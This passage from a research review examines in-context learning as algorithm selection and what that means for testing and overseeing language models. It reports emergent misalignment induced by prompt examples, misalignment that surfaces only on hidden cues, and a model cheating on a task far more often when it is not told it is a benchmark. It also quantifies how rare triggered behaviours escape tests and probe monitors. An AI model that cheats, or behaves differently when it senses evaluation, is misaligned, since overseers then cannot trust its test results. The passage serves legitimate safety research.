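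This is strong evidence that the outputs are Bayesian on this task, but weaker evidence about how the network produces them. Bayesian predictions minimize the training loss, so any network that trains well enough will match them, whatever it computes inside. Dalal and colleagues did not probe the activations, and they gave the two classes equal shares in every experiment.

Training does not always produce a network that predicts as well as Bayes' rule. Networks learned to recognize rotations, f(x) = x + c modulo 16, when each symbol had a fixed meaning, but networks with up to 316 million parameters failed when the meanings changed in every prompt, even though a header listed the new ones. Networks with up to 25 million parameters also failed on f(x) = ax + b modulo 17 with ordinary numbers. Bayes' rule needs only a few examples to identify the function in these cases, so anyone who claims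 that transformers are simply Bayesian would have to explain these failures.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. The probability that hypothesis k gives to all the labels is a product of one-step predictions:

log p(y₁, …, y_N | k) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | examples before i, k).

Bayes' rule therefore also scores a hypothesis on examples not yet used to fit it. It differs from post-ICL validation in four ways, each of which suggests a test: it scores the hypothesis on every example, adds the scores instead of averaging them, accounts for the size of the error expected under the hypothesis, and includes the pretraining shares.

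- **Pretraining shares.** Train one network with 90% low-noise prompts and another with 10%. On the same prompt, the Bayesian odds for low noise differ by a factor of 81 between the two, while a comparison of validation losses gives the same result. The test needs short prompts, where the examples do not settle the matter. Deora and colleagues did vary the shares from 10% to 90%, but with sequences long enough for the data to outweigh them. Yadlowsky and colleagues saw small deviations that faded as the number of examples grew, as Bayes' rule predicts, though imperfect training could also cause them.
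- **Inputs.** If two tasks have different typical inputs, Bayes' rule counts the inputs as evidence, and validation looks only at errors on the labels. Lin and Lee proved in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) that the Bayesian weights shift toward the task with more similar inputs. Wang and colleagues confirmed this numerically from the formula, not in a trained network.
- **Number of examples.** In the regression task with 10 or 20 relevant inputs, exact Bayesian prediction has no error after 11 noise-free examples of the simpler kind. A network that sets three aside has only eight left to determine 10 coefficients, so it must make errors.
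- **Functions between the classes.** No function with two nonzero coefficients can fit 16 noise-free examples from a function with four. Exact Bayesian averaging over the mixture used by Yadlowsky and colleagues would thus put all its weight on the dense class, but their network's predictions lay between the two. A rule that tolerates small differences in fit would produce such a blend, and so would a Bayesian calculation that assumes some noise.

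The last test is informative because such functions almost never occur in pretraining, so giving the Bayesian answer on them would have barely reduced the training loss.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, identified a mechanism on a simpler task. In their sequences, each symbol depends on the one k steps earlier. The transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, but k varies, and the network has to infer it. They constructed a three-layer attention-only transformer for this task. Its first layer scores how well each possible k explains each symbol, the second averages the scores over the sequence, and the third turns the averages into weights and copies the symbol from the chosen distance. Trained networks performed as well as this construction and had similar attention patterns. Attention-only networks with two layers could not solve the task.

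The construction by D'Angelo and colleagues scores every candidate on the prompt, as validation does, but sets no examples aside, because the transition probabilities are already in the network's weights. It also differs from exact Bayesian averaging. Under Bayes' rule the evidence adds up, so doubling the length of a sequence roughly squares the odds between two values of k. In the construction, the weight on each candidate depends on its average score multiplied by a fixed constant, so the odds level off as the sequence gets longer. Measuring how a trained network's confidence grows with length would help show which rule it follows.

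## Large language models: what selection from the prompt means for prediction and oversight

Bai and colleagues' theorems and experiments concern regression and classification on lists of numbers. The researchers make no claim about overseeing AI systems, so any conclusion about supervising a deployed language model is an inference that depends on whether large language models also choose among learned procedures according to the prompt. There is some evidence that they do, but it doesn't show how they make that choice.

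### Selection in pretrained language models

Wang and colleagues gave a language model sentences that a reader could sort by sentiment, subject (science, sports or arts) or continent. In each prompt, one of these criteria determined the labels, which were meaningless strings such as "RqF", so the model had to infer the criterion from the examples. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 128, its answers came to fit the true criterion much better than the other two. The model was selecting a task, not a base algorithm. It could presumably already classify sentences by sentiment and subject, and the examples determined which classification it gave.

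Wang and colleagues found that a new rule was much harder to learn. They took words from the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and assigned each to one of ten label words using a random linear rule on the first 30 entries of the word's vector. With up to 1,000 examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. The rule has only 300 coefficients, so an ordinary linear classifier fitted to 1,000 examples would do far better. The model did well when the same ten word-label pairs repeated and it only had to retrieve a label it had already seen.

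Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type network on rules of this kind, and it solved the task, so transformers can learn it. Llama probably failed because the task was unfamiliar, but the comparison doesn't prove this, since the small network worked with vectors of 20 entries and Llama's have 4,096.

Other researchers have found that language models can fit numerical functions or recognize an author's style from examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues reply that the pretraining data may have included similar tasks. This is plausible, but it makes their claim hard to test on large models. Nobody can list every kind of task in the pretraining data, so any success could be explained afterward by saying the model had seen similar tasks.

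More recent models had a related weakness. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reported that open models often failed to use new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal activations encoded those meanings. The best closed reasoning models tested could not reliably use new patterns either. These findings date from February 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and may not hold for those models.

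### Examples that change unrelated answers

A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it after fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied when examples in the prompt have the same effect.

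Each of their prompts contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. The advice appeared as earlier questions with the assistant's answers in one condition, and the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents in the other. A second model scored the responses, and a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

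A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often with examples than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice that Liu and colleagues drew for each subject. It also remained when they dropped every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. On the 35 questions left, the finance examples produced 28.6% misaligned answers and the documents 1.1%. Human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from confirmed the difference.

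Both the content and the form of the examples mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reckless advice with safe advice of the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers, even when it was instructed to continue in the same style.

The results differed on other models. The finance gap was 10.9 points on Grok 4.1, and there was no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In-context learning alone therefore does not produce this behavior, and something in a model's training can prevent it.

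One could infer that the Gemini result is a case of selection, in which the examples bring out a reckless character that the model learned in pretraining, and the model then answers the next question as that character. But Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern, and they do not identify a single internal mechanism. The theorems by Bai and colleagues don't cover this case either, because in them the new x comes from the same task as the examples.

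Harmless examples may have similar effects. Fine-tuning a model on a few facts about a historical figure can lead it to adopt that person's views, and the LessWrong post *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* argues that prompt examples alone can produce the same kind of broad change in behavior. But the effect did not appear with three datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

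### How predictable the change is

If examples shift behavior in a regular way, a developer could predict the shift. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then modeled p, the probability that the next answer matches the persona, by Bayes' rule. In simplified form,

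log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, a reflects how likely the persona is before any examples, and b and α describe how quickly the evidence accumulates.

This formula can produce sudden changes. With the illustrative values a = −5, b = 1 and α = 0.5, the model matches the persona 5% of the time after 4 examples, 27% after 16, 73% after 36 and 95% after 64. A developer who tested with four examples would conclude that the model rarely adopts the persona.

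Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it toward or away from the persona. In their formula, steering changes a, which shifts the whole curve. For steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, its predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over five personas. The formula can therefore predict behavior for a persona someone has already measured, but it doesn't identify other personas that a developer should look for.

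The fitted evidence grows more slowly with N than it would under exact Bayesian updating, so the model's behavior is only roughly Bayesian. The curve also doesn't describe every case. For Gemini, Liu and colleagues found the largest effect with two to eight finance examples and a smaller effect with longer prompts, where the model refused more often.

### What a test can miss

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently on different prompts. The concern is that if the prompt helps determine which procedure the model runs, a test measures only the procedures that its prompts bring out. This applies to any system whose behavior depends on its input, so the argument does not rely on the mechanisms in the proofs. The work on algorithm selection adds a concrete example of a network that can run one method on some prompts and another on the rest, without any label that marks the difference.

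Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 triggers a different procedure, and that an evaluator draws 1,000 test prompts at random from the same source as real use. The probability that none of them triggers it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the evaluator misses it 37% of the time. A service that handles a million prompts a day would meanwhile run the procedure about 1,000 times a day. The result depends heavily on how often the triggering prompts occur in the test set:

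| Share of test prompts that trigger the procedure | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| None | 100% | no number is enough |

A test can also trigger the different procedure without producing a visibly bad answer. If the procedure gives a visibly bad answer only 30% of the time, roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues found on Gemini, and 1 in 1,000 tests triggers it, then 1,000 tests have a 74% chance of showing no bad answers.

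The last row of the table is the most serious case, because a larger test set doesn't help. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an example in fine-tuned models. Researchers had tried to counter emergent misalignment by mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning or training on it afterward. These models could look safe in ordinary evaluations, but the misalignment returned when test prompts included cues from the original training context. The behavior came from fine-tuning rather than learning from the prompt, but the testing problem is the same.

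Evaluators who suspect that a certain cue triggers a rare behavior can put that cue in every test prompt instead of sampling prompts at random. The behavior is then easy to find, so the calculation applies to cues that nobody has thought to test.

### Capability elicitation

Tests can also miss skills, because a low score may only mean that the prompts were wrong. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous skill therefore needs capability elicitation, which is the search for prompts, tools or extra training that bring out a model's best performance.

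*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) presents a theory of how far prompting can replace fine-tuning. The main theorem states that a base model with the fine-tuning data in its prompt can match the fine-tuned model's output probabilities to within any chosen error. It assumes unlimited context length, unlimited computing power and access to the fine-tuning data. If the theorem held for real models, an evaluator could find every skill that fine-tuning adds by putting enough examples in the prompt.

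The proof does not establish this for any particular model. It relies on the Turing completeness of transformers, which means that a transformer with suitable weights and unlimited resources can carry out any computation. But a pretrained model's weights are fixed and may not be suitable. The same gap exists between Bai and colleagues' construction and a trained network.

Sharma also derives bounds on how many examples are enough. The bounds include a separate term for the model's own error in learning from the prompt. The theory assumes this error is small, but it was large for Llama-3-8B on the new classification rule. For linear classification with an error of 0.1, about 500 examples are enough. For text generation with 100 contexts and a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, the worst-case figure is 4.6 billion samples, thousands of times more than a context window of a million tokens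 can hold. Sharma suggests reducing the number needed by choosing examples similar to the question, but reports no experiments.

For now, failure after extensive prompting is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. The open models that Lepori and colleagues tested, for example, encoded information that they failed to use. A cautious evaluator would also fine-tune the model on the task to see whether the skill appears.

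### Reasons for less concern

In the controlled experiments, networks mostly selected among the kinds of function they were trained on. If large models are limited in the same way, examples in a prompt can bring out existing behaviors but seldom create new ones. Evaluators could then predict a model's behavior better by studying the behaviors that training is likely to have produced. This limit is less reassuring for a model trained on much of the internet, because its existing behaviors include giving reckless advice.

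Small changes in wording also don't always change which algorithm a model selects. In Zhang and Ma's experiments, the 306-million-parameter model appeared to use the same algorithm in 94.8% of cases after changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning. A separate program given only hand-computed statistics of the examples identified the right algorithm slightly more reliably than the model's own answers did, with an F1 score of 87.5 against 84.1. An observer could therefore have predicted much of the selection from the prompt alone. But Zhang and Ma knew which statistics mattered because they had designed the tasks, and nobody knows which ones matter for ordinary text.

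Overseers could also monitor the choice of algorithm inside the model, with probes like those Zhang and Ma used on their small networks. But Zhang and Ma say their results do not establish that pretrained language models use the same mechanism.

Even a fairly good signal would be hard to use for rare events. The best probe on the 306-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.91. Suppose a monitor with this AUC is used to detect a procedure that occurs in 1 prompt in 1,000, and its scores for prompts with and without the procedure follow normal distributions with equal spread. If its threshold lets 1% of ordinary prompts raise an alarm, it detects about a third of the real cases. In 100,000 prompts, that means about 33 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Such a monitor could help choose prompts for closer review, but it could not safely block answers by itself.

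Post-ICL validation and pre-ICL testing, the two mechanisms in Bai and colleagues' proofs, serve only to fit the data in the prompt. They involve no goals and no intent to mislead. To deceive its evaluators, a model would need much more, including some way to represent the evaluation and a reason to respond to it.

### Models that recognize a test

Current models sometimes behave differently when they appear to be in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. With the same sentence, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

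If 34% were the rate in ordinary use, an evaluation that the model recognized as a test would understate the problem by a factor of about five. But the result comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence could also act as a reminder to follow the rules, so the model isn't necessarily concealing anything.

Anthropic looks for this kind of recognition in its models' internal activations. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% in those of Claude Opus 5.5 scored high on evaluation awareness, meaning that the activations linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema argues, these percentages do not show whether the recognition made the behavior better or worse, or by how much, and Anthropic's system card provides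 little on either question. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

The change in behavior in peralice's experiment is not evidence that language models use pre-ICL testing. In both cases a network computes some feature of the prompt and then changes how it answers, but this description fits almost any behavior that depends on context. The proved mechanism depends on a statistic of labeled examples. In the experiment, the feature was a sentence about the purpose of the task, and the model had no labeled examples to fit.

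Intervening on the activations could show more about the cause. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness and on inhibiting its internal representations. If a model's behavior changes when researchers suppress such a representation, but not when they suppress unrelated ones, then recognizing a test probably affects the behavior. Evidence for pre-ICL testing would also have to identify an internal quantity that tracks a statistic of the prompt's examples and controls which of several learned algorithms produces the answer.
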